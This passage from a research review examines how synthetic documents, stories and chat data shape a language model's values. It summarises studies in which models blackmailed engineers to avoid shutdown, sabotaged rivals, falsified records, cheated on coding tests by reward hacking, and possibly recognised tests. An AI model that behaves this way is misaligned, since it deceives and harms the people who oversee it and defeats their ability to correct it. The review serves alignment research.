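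Training on each set of documents gave better results than training on its chat version, both on factual recall of the constitution and on a test for hallucination (invented content). The documents were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that documents work better because a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining and learns from chat mainly how to use that knowledge. A chat in which the assistant explains an unfamiliar constitution could teach the model that the content is true, but it could also teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject. They list the advantage of documents among the results they don't fully understand.

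Slocum and colleagues tried to implant false facts in a model with synthetic chats that repeated them. The chats worked less well than documents when the researchers trained the model only on the assistant's replies, as is usual, but just as well when they also trained it on the user's messages. This suggests that the chat format itself doesn't make chats less effective. A model that learns both sides of a conversation is in effect trained on a transcript, so the result fits Anthropic's hypothesis. A developer who trains only on the assistant's replies could therefore lose some of the benefit of chat data.

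Of Anthropic's three tests, the open-ended questions are the most relevant to values, and they show the smallest difference. The comparison is good evidence that documents teach a model more about its constitution than conversations do, but weak evidence that documents give it better values.

### The compassion documents

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report a much larger advantage for documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that associate concern for animals with good results and with helpful, honest AI systems. The documents contain no instructions to care about animals. They trained another copy of the model on questions with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about situations that affect animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8 percent and the other scored 40.4 percent.

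The comparison is far from even. The model trained on documents had 5.12 million tokens to learn from, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million for the model trained on answers. Those answers averaged 74 tokens, while the test grades a response on up to 13 points, such as whether it offers less harmful alternatives and discusses trade-offs. A model that has learned to answer briefly will miss many of these. That would explain why the answer-trained model's score rose to 51.7 percent after 5,000 further examples that had nothing to do with animals. By then the document-trained model's score had fallen to 52.2 percent, leaving the two about equal.

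The grading may also have favoured the documents, since the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote them and scored the answers. When other models wrote the documents from the same templates, scores fell from 46.7 percent to 37.3 percent with Grok 4 Fast and 38.4 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but the drop could also occur if Gemini gives higher scores to answers phrased like its own writing.

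Comparisons between different sets of documents are more informative. Documents that presented compassion as typical of AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate than documents about welfare that didn't mention AI, as one would expect if the model acts on descriptions of itself. Documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards humans, whom they never mentioned, than documents about urban density did. These results are all based on what the model writes about moral questions, and no test gave it a tempting chance to do harm.

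### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic used honeypots to test its documents, and the best results came from a mix that included fiction. In a first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model the constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that embodies it. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories clearly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other behaviours tested.

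They later wrote about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens in total) that show an AI with good "mental health", meaning that it sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories are about a hard conversation with a user. The narration describes how the AI reaches its decisions and what it experiences, which an ordinary chat reply has little room for. Adding the stories to the constitutional documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

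The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent after training on a large set of constitutional documents with an emphasis on such stories. This is a large drop for training that included no similar situations, though the model still chose blackmail in about one run in five. Benefits of this kind also lasted through reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear what the stories contributed. The blackmail rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens, so some of the gain from adding stories may come from the extra text. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well as those about psychological health. The experiment also does not show that documents work better than chat. Anthropic's far smaller set of ethical-advice chats almost eliminated misbehaviour in honeypots, although that experiment started with a finished model that misbehaved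 much less.

Other fiction has worked less well. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues put well-behaved AI systems into 5,219 public-domain stories totaling about 881 million tokens. These stories averaged nearly 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, compared with about 2,500 for Anthropic's. Synthetic documents dense with information about how an AI should behave did much better than the stories. The researchers suggest that this density is one possible reason. The AI in the stories was often not the main character.

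A model can also pick up traits from characters who are not AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In another experiment, with Kimi-K2.6, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, but the helper never mentioned it and still gave good advice. After training, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

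Models picked up more from characters who resembled the assistant. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. So an admirable character may have little influence if it is nothing like an assistant, while a flaw in a helpful character could easily carry over to the model. In the main experiments, the training stories were formatted as replies to users' requests for a story. Stories in chat format can therefore shape a model's character too, which makes the effect of Anthropic's stories harder to attribute to the document format.

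### Knowing a character and acting as it

The models that Anthropic trained on constitutional documents described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that a model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. The difference remained when they added high-quality chat examples that followed the constitution, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. Documents can teach a model in detail what Claude is like, but the model also has to treat that description as being about itself.

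Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a model can know and endorse a set of rules without following them. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a Charter that ignores price, and trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow it. One model was then fine-tuned on choices that fit both the Charter and the lowest price, and it followed the Charter in 90 percent of cases where the two conflicted. The rate was 13 percent when a few of the fine-tuning examples favoured price over the Charter. In conversation, both versions knew the Charter and endorsed it about equally. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

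Even training that combines documents with chat can teach a model a constitution without making it safer. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on documents, then on chat, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded following a constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm, preferring certain cheeses and favouring America. The trained models almost always picked the right cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. But in honeypots about agentic misalignment, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third about as often.

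This constitution may have been a poor fit for the test. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, models often justified blackmail by citing their assigned goal of serving American interests, and a rule favouring America could strengthen that goal. The result still shows that a model can learn its constitution's preferences without becoming less likely to misbehave in a honeypot.

### Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind tried both documents and conversations on a large commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) describes training the model to have a list of good traits. The documents included Reddit threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini that displays the traits. For the conversations, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered requests for difficult advice in a way that showed a trait without mentioning it.

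They then tested the model in four settings unlike this training. It acted as a therapist for a simulated client with delusions, worked toward a target under pressure to break rules, had access to email in honeypot scenarios, and talked for five turns with another model that tried to make it violate a trait.

Chat training improved the results in all four settings, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Document training improved the results in most of them and often added to the benefit of chat. Documents improved knowledge of the traits much more than chat did. The researchers tested this knowledge with abstract questions, such as what three important values are, and scored how well the answers matched the list of traits. Early versions trained on documents could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

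The two datasets differed in content, and the chat examples were closer in form to the tests than the documents were. The results are therefore better evidence about two practical training recipes than about the formats themselves. Like Anthropic's comparison, they show the clearest advantage for documents in knowledge. It is less certain that documents improve conduct. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) tested documents about AI alignment and found no clear improvement on the more realistic chat and agentic evaluations.

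Document training was also hard to get right. The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks without good results and often saw severe losses of ability. These losses can look like good behaviour, because a model that can no longer use an email tool cannot send a blackmail email. The team had better results when it trained on documents before training the model to chat, and when it planned which trait each document would show, how Gemini would show it and why Gemini's action counted as an example. The team did not test these choices separately. Repeated patterns in the synthetic data also caused problems.

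### Why the stage of training matters

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, offer an explanation for some of this damage. Documents often mention invented people, companies and products. When a finished chat model learns from them, it also starts to treat unrelated invented things as real, and its preferences become less definite. The researchers avoid part of the damage by training the base model on the documents and then adding the resulting change in its weights to the chat model:

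θ_new = θ_chat + Δ_documents

where θ stands for a model's weights. They call this grafting. It approximates training on documents first and on chat afterwards, without the cost of repeating the chat training.

The table compares the two methods for Qwen3-14B, with documents that describe one of four unusual behaviours, such as self-promotion. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of options, where P is the probability that the model prefers one option to the other. It is zero if P is 0.5 for every pair. All values in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

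| | Original chat model | Documents on the chat model | Grafted from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1 | 55 | 25 |
| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) is real | 3 | 53 | 18 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Strength of the described behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

Grafting kept most of the intended behaviour here but lost much more of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Putting a special tag before every document also removed much of the confusion about what is real, but it too weakened the behaviour. The direct method's effect on preferences matters for character because a model with less definite preferences is less likely to act consistently. That effect also complicates the compassion study, which compared documents with chat by training a model that had already learned to chat.

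### Describing a character and showing it at work

Documents appear to teach a model what a character is like, including details it can recall later, while chat appears to teach it more reliably how to act as that character when someone asks for help. This difference is partly due to content, because chat examples show the assistant doing something, while many documents only describe the assistant.

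Baines and colleagues tested whether documents that describe a rule being followed work as well as documents that show a character applying it. Two of the Charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53 percent of the time after training on the Charter documents, compared with 19 percent after training on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37 and 26 percent. When the researchers replaced every document that showed a clerk applying either rule with the same amount of text describing clerks who follow the rule, the gain shrank in both models. A developer who wants documents to change conduct should therefore fill them with examples of the character making decisions. Such examples may also be part of why Anthropic's stories helped.

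## Does character learned early survive later training?

Character that a model learns from documents in midtraining has to survive chat training, and often reinforcement learning too, because people only use the finished model. Some researchers add text about values even earlier, during pretraining, so its effect has to survive more training.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Much of what people have written about AI is about machines that deceive their makers, seize power or resist being switched off. In March 2025, the researcher Alex Turner suggested the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, which holds that a model trained on such writing may learn to expect bad behaviour from AIs, then behave that way when someone tells it that it is an AI.

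*Alignment Pretraining* describes the first controlled test of the idea. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on an ordinary mix of web text. For another, they used a keyword list to filter out discussion of AI, which removed about 9 percent of the documents. For two more, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary mix, making up about 1 percent of the tokens. In these documents an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and it chooses well in the set for one model and badly in the set for the other. The documents look like news articles, research papers or plot summaries, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

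The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 scenarios and none for the other 1,503.

On the scenarios with matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent with AI discussion removed, 51 percent with added documents about misaligned AI, and 9 percent with added documents about aligned AI. On the scenarios without matching documents, the rates were 40, 22, 40 and 6 percent, in the same order, so the benefit of the aligned documents extended beyond the situations they describe.

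The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is weaker. A model that guessed would score 50 percent, so 45 percent shows little preference either way. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50 percent. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so part of the gap between 45 and 31 percent may come from how the models handle multiple-choice questions.

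The hypothesis has clearer support when the documents about misaligned AI are concentrated. When Tice and colleagues added them only at the very end of training, the model chose badly 74 percent of the time on matching scenarios and 68 percent on the others. Such documents can clearly make a base model choose badly, but it is uncertain how much effect they have in the usual amount.

### What chat training leaves behind

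The researchers then gave all the models the same chat training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents, before and after this training. The last two columns differ only in the system prompt.

| Text about AI | Base model | Chat model told it is an AI assistant | Chat model told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
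|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 41 | 34 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned AI, at the very end | 74 | 48 | 43 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Aligned AI, at the very end | 1 | 14 | 9 |

Most of the benefit of the aligned documents survived chat training. With the AI-assistant prompt, the model that had them throughout training was 36 points better than the ordinary model before chat training and 29 points better afterwards. Adding them only at the very end of the training before chat training gave a larger advantage at first, 44 points, but this shrank to 27. The two approaches therefore finished almost level, though the late one used less than a tenth as much synthetic text.

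This is useful because a developer can add documents to an existing base model and try several versions without repeating pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their compassion documents late, and they take the small remaining difference as a sign that their results may understate what earlier training could do.

In the strangest row, the model that read documents about misaligned AI throughout training did slightly worse than the ordinary model before chat training and much better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. If so, the simple form of the hypothesis fails here, since the finished model did not act out what it had read. However, the model that read such documents at the very end did finish somewhat worse than the ordinary one.

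The 9 percent rate is also close to that of OLMo 2, a model of similar size that was not trained on such documents and chose badly 8 percent of the time with the same prompt. OLMo 2 is more capable and had different chat training, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that good general training can reach the same score. The chat training in this experiment may also have suited the test poorly. Its safety examples mostly concern toxic content and misuse, while the test scenarios concern deception and power-seeking. The researchers blame this mismatch for the increase in bad choices among models trained on aligned documents.

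Only part of the models' early character also seems to have survived. Chat training removed most of the differences between their scores on a personality questionnaire for traits such as manipulativeness and callousness. Questionnaires are weak evidence of how a model behaves, but the scenario test also relies on written choices, and these models were too small for tests that require them to act.

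Tice and colleagues trained the finished models further on about 1.9 million conversations of quiz questions and Python code. This harmless training hardly changed the rates of misaligned choices, so the advantage survived. They also trained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made all of them broadly misaligned, and no type of pretraining consistently protected them. After training on risky financial advice, a model whose pretraining had included aligned documents throughout recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

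### The same documents in a reasoning model

*Alignment Pretraining* did not include reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training for the strongest models. OpenAI included it in a March 2026 experiment on a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

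Of the three models, the one trained with aligned documents did best on the scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining* and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the scenarios without matching documents.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests that were more realistic. One of these uses real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and another is a version of the blackmail scenario. On five of the seven, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, but the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set.

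The three models' average scores also did not differ significantly on tests in which they acted as agents. These tests included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model can only pass by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best of the three on a test about falsifying logs and worst on one about verifying a long document.

These results are hard to explain if a model just copies the AIs it reads about, because the misaligned documents should then have made it worse than no documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents make failures of alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This might also explain why misaligned documents throughout pretraining led to a better chat model in the earlier study. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents make a model better at recognising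 tests, in which case it would score well without being any more trustworthy.

In the realistic tests, reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, even though that training had no safety component.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. On the questions they shared, both found an effect in the same direction. OpenAI's results mainly show that success on those questions is a poor predictor of how a model behaves in a long conversation or with access to tools.

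### Documents followed by harmlessness training

Kutasov and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion using documents about Claude's constitution. They prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line.

| Starting point | Constitutional documents | Chat data before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic, mostly maths, code and other harmless tasks |
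| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples about avoiding harm |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, and tested them along the way on honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated assessment of alignment. The advantage from the documents and the good chat data lasted through this training, although the baseline also improved. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the early data and the reinforcement learning strengthen each other and produce a better final model.

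The first two versions differ only in the documents, so comparing them shows the documents' effect. In the third and fourth versions, it is harder to separate the effect of the documents from that of the good chat data, because no version had the good chat data without the documents. Anthropic's small set of ethical advice almost eliminated misbehaviour on honeypots by itself, so the effect of good chat data alone might have lasted just as well.

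The later training was also an unusually easy test of whether the model would keep what it had learned, because it rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encourage. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. They also found that reinforcement learning improved the model's recall of the constitution without improving its answers to open-ended questions about values, and they cannot explain why.

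Anthropic has used these methods in every production Claude model since Opus 4.5. The conditions there are less favourable, because those models also learn to code and carry out long tasks. Their alignment scores have improved, but Anthropic changed much else about its safety training over the same period, so this is weak evidence that the documents' effects lasted through later training.

### Values from the first token

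If character learned in midtraining fades, one possible remedy is to teach it earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried starting at the first token of pretraining. They had a language model write short reflections on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. By volume, half of these documents were harmful and half were harmless. Each reflection follows a special token that marks the assistant's turn. The reflections are in the first person, average 53 tokens and relate the passage to a constitution, often citing an article by number. They added only about 0.55 percent to the training text.

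The main models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, one on the same reflections only in midtraining, one on them in both stages, and one on none. All then learned to chat from 300,000 conversations in which the answers expressed the same persona. The comparison of early and late reflections is well controlled because the early-only and late-only models trained on exactly the same tokens.

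Adding reflections only in midtraining was enough for the model to resist jailbreaks at least as well as the one that had reflections throughout. The timing mattered more for values. One test uses dilemmas such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. The model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones, which hardly differed from the model with none. Early reflections also shifted the model's highest-ranked values from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice.

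This seems to contradict the finding that documents added late in training provide most of the benefit. The difference may come from how closely the documents matched the tests. *Alignment Pretraining* used documents written around its test scenarios, and seeing closely related examples late in training may be enough to change a model's choices in those scenarios. Minder and colleagues did not write their reflections with the test dilemmas in mind. Their result could also depend on scale or chance, since early reflections had an advantage of only about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and each version was trained only once.

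Whether the early values lasted also depended on later training. When Minder and colleagues replaced the matching chat answers with ordinary ones from public datasets, most of the extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They call the missing step persona binding, which means getting the model to answer as the persona it learned in pretraining. A developer could therefore instill values in pretraining and lose them by using standard chat data.

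When binding worked, some things carried over that the chat data never mentioned. In one experiment, the researchers removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article, at about 21 percent of its rate after the full chat training, while the model without reflections never did. The citations must have come from pretraining, though citing an article is closer to knowing about it than to acting on it.

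Minder and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 60,000 chemistry-teaching examples. All of them became worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, although those with early reflections stayed ahead. Early training did not protect refusals. One set of harmful requests had succeeded about 2 percent of the time, and after the fine-tuning it succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original chat data brought the rate back to about 2 percent for every model and reversed most of the decline on values. This small set of examples did more to preserve behaviour than the timing of the reflections did.

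The experiments did not include reinforcement learning. They measured values by comparing the probabilities the model gave to written options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

### Later training that pulls away

Anthropic's reinforcement learning was consistent with its documents, while OpenAI's was mostly unrelated to them. Other experiments show that even slight pressure from later training towards something else can override an early lesson.

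In the shipping world that Baines and colleagues invented, 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2 percent) turned a model away from its Charter. A similar number of examples favouring the Charter had the opposite effect on a model that had read about clerks who minimise cost, reducing how often it chose the cheaper crew from 92 percent to 46 percent. Varying these examples changed behaviour more than varying the amount of midtraining, which went up to a billion tokens in the largest model.

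Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even when no example favoured price over the Charter. The researchers rewarded a version of Gemma 4 for choices that were right under both the Charter and the lowest price. After supervised fine-tuning on such choices, the model trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew. This may be because picking the lowest price is simpler than applying seven rules and earned the same reward. Models that reasoned before answering started with a smaller advantage but lost only a little of it.

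Part of what a model learned early can fade even when later training data support another part. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about an imaginary "Python 4", then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its unusual rules. At every model size, the models then used those four rules more often, but used four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, less often than before.

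A harder test is whether documents can change what a model learns from later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether documents could replace an inoculation prompt by telling a model in advance that cheating on coding tasks is acceptable. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present cheating as useful because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model could pass them only by cheating.

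The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke well of cheating, defended this view when challenged and approved of its own cheating answers. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, four training runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Using an inoculation prompt during the same reinforcement learning kept misalignment close to that of models that never cheated.

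Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. When their documents linked cheating to ethical views previously unrelated to it, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. This result fits their explanation, but they trained on the documents after the model had already learned to chat, which is known to cause damage of its own. In one test, misalignment had increased before any reinforcement learning began. Training a base model on the documents might work better.

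*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* offers some evidence that what a model learns early can survive later training. A base model with 120 billion weights read documents that assign unsafe behaviour to a mode marked by a new token. It then learned to chat from 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the token. Next, the researchers trained it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. On broader tests without the token, it gave misaligned answers 17 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a model that had not read the documents. The association had survived chat training and still changed what the model learned afterwards. But the method did not work reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion weights, and ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well.

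### Why the results differ

The table sets the four main studies side by side. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models.

| Study | Model | Early text | Later training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion weights | Various AIs making one high-stakes choice | Chat and preference training | Two-option scenarios, many matched to the documents | Most of the advantage lasted |
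| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Documents from the same collection | Reasoning training on maths and code, no safety training | The same scenarios, then chat and agent tests | Advantage on the scenarios, none on average in agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Haiku class | Documents about Claude's constitution | Chat training, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Honeypots, constitution questions and an automated assessment | Advantage lasted |
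| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion weights | First-person reflections on web text | Matching chat data, then chemistry for some tests | Written dilemmas, constitution questions and jailbreaks | Early values kept their lead, refusals did not |

The real conflict is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results, because both companies tested models as agents in situations unlike those in the documents. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens in each set and Anthropic's largest constitutional corpora were about the same size. Model size is harder to rule out, but the studies show no simple trend. The benefit of early reflections grew with model size, while the special token worked in a medium-sized model but not reliably in a smaller or a larger one.

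The content of the documents is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's documents describe many fictional AIs, each in a single scenario, whereas Anthropic's describe one character and its reasons at length, and the model then learns to answer as that character. Minder and colleagues found that reflections written in the third person did little to improve a small model's grasp of the constitution, which suggests that a model has to connect the text with its own role. But Anthropic also reduced misbehaviour with stories about AIs other than Claude, so a named character cannot be essential.

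Later training is at least as likely an explanation. Anthropic rewarded the behaviour its documents describe, and OpenAI rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems. The Gemma result shows that reinforcement learning can shrink an advantage from early training even when the rewards favour neither what the model learned first nor the alternative.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's effect faded during reinforcement learning. The model may never have applied the documents to agent tasks, which would be a failure to generalise that better documents might fix. If the model did behave better as an agent before reinforcement learning and then stopped, the remedy would have to come during or after that training.

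One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train three copies of the same base model, one on OpenAI's aligned documents, one on constitutional documents and one on the same amount of ordinary text. After identical chat training, each copy would go through two kinds of reinforcement learning, one on maths and code and the other on harmlessness, for the same number of steps. They would run the same honeypots before reinforcement learning and at intervals during it, and would repeat the training several times for each condition.

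If the result depends on the documents' content, the constitutional documents should keep their advantage under both kinds of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's documents should show little advantage under either. If it depends on later training, both sets should start with an advantage and keep it only when the rewards favour harmlessness. If OpenAI's documents show no advantage even before reinforcement learning, that would mean they never affected how the model behaves as an agent. Training another copy of the model on misaligned documents would test whether the topic alone explains any gain.

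Anthropic could run a cheaper version of the experiment by training its four existing starting points with reinforcement learning on only maths and code. Adding a fifth starting point, trained on the good chat data but no documents, would show whether the documents are needed.

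## Do explanations teach more than examples of good behaviour?

Training on Anthropic's small set of ethical advice almost eliminated misbehaviour in honeypots, without any documents about Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because the advice explains why one action is better than another. They came to this view after a more obvious approach had mostly failed.

### Ten thousand resisted temptations

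Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in situations much like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. A language model then discarded the responses in which the assistant took the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens. The average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

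Using the preference model from Claude's training to choose responses worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this model, like Claude at the time, was bad at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

They then added an instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote the responses, and removed it before training. The best version told Claude to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only the responses that resisted temptation. Training on these reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent, and expanding the set to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

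Responses written under the instruction contained fuller ethical reasoning. In one, an assistant tempted to alter performance data recognises that this would falsify records, and plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. But responses written without the instruction also contained reasons. In one, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing vessels refuses to sabotage a competitor because that "would compromise my integrity". The experiment therefore compares brief ethical reasoning with fuller reasoning. The instruction also favoured particular conduct, such as reporting openly and deferring to people, so some of the gain may come from better examples of what to do.

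In another variant, the researchers trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by a system prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report that this reduced misbehaviour more, but give no figure. The method is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the model is trained to behave well when a prompt pushes it to behave badly.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

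Training on near copies of a test makes the test less useful for detecting problems elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built the "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The dataset took six steps to produce, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the writing:

1. Divide the constitution into small sections.
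2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude revise the prompt, for example by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
5. Generate a response under a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

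In an example the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid says that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10 percent of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay this causes, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit for automated responses. Claude declines to name a number because the operations teams, the company's leaders and perhaps regulators should weigh the trade-offs. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, then suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

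With 3 million tokens of such conversations, Sonnet 4 did as well on the honeypots as it had with 85 million tokens of staged temptations. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. It scored higher than models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of temptations. The audit result is the best evidence that the advice improved the model's behaviour beyond the honeypots.

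However, the advice is closer to the honeypots than its format suggests. To produce the scenarios, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid conversation is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, an issue that also arises when an AI blackmails an engineer to prevent its shutdown. The model had to apply the lesson in a new role, but the subject was partly familiar.

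Three scenarios also leave many kinds of misconduct untested, even if the rate on them is near zero. After the original blackmail problem had largely gone away in Claude, Anthropic looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy.

### What the final rewrite changed

Kutasov and colleagues tested two of the method's six steps by removing one at a time. The full method had a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent. Skipping the revision of the prompts raised the rate to 2 percent, which is within the margin of error, while skipping the final rewrite of the responses raised it to 19 percent.

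Extended thinking was off, so "reasons" again means the explanation the user sees. The responses before the final rewrite probably had such explanations too, since Claude wrote them as advice on ethical problems under a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. If the starting rate was the same 22 percent as before, training on those responses hardly helped, so including some kind of explanation was evidently not enough.

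The rewrite may have helped by supplying better reasons, changing the advice, or making the responses more careful and consistent in general. The ablation shows that the step as a whole helped, but it cannot separate these effects. A fairer test of reasons would use two sets of equally polished responses that give the same advice for different reasons.

### The same advice for different reasons

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a small version of that test. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,500 answers to everyday questions that involve animals. It then rewrote each answer to make the concern for animals more explicit, and rewrote it again to replace that concern with practical reasons. For example, both rewrites advise a user to move a harmless spider outdoors instead of killing it. One explains that the spider may have experiences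 that matter morally, while the other says that moving it avoids a mess.

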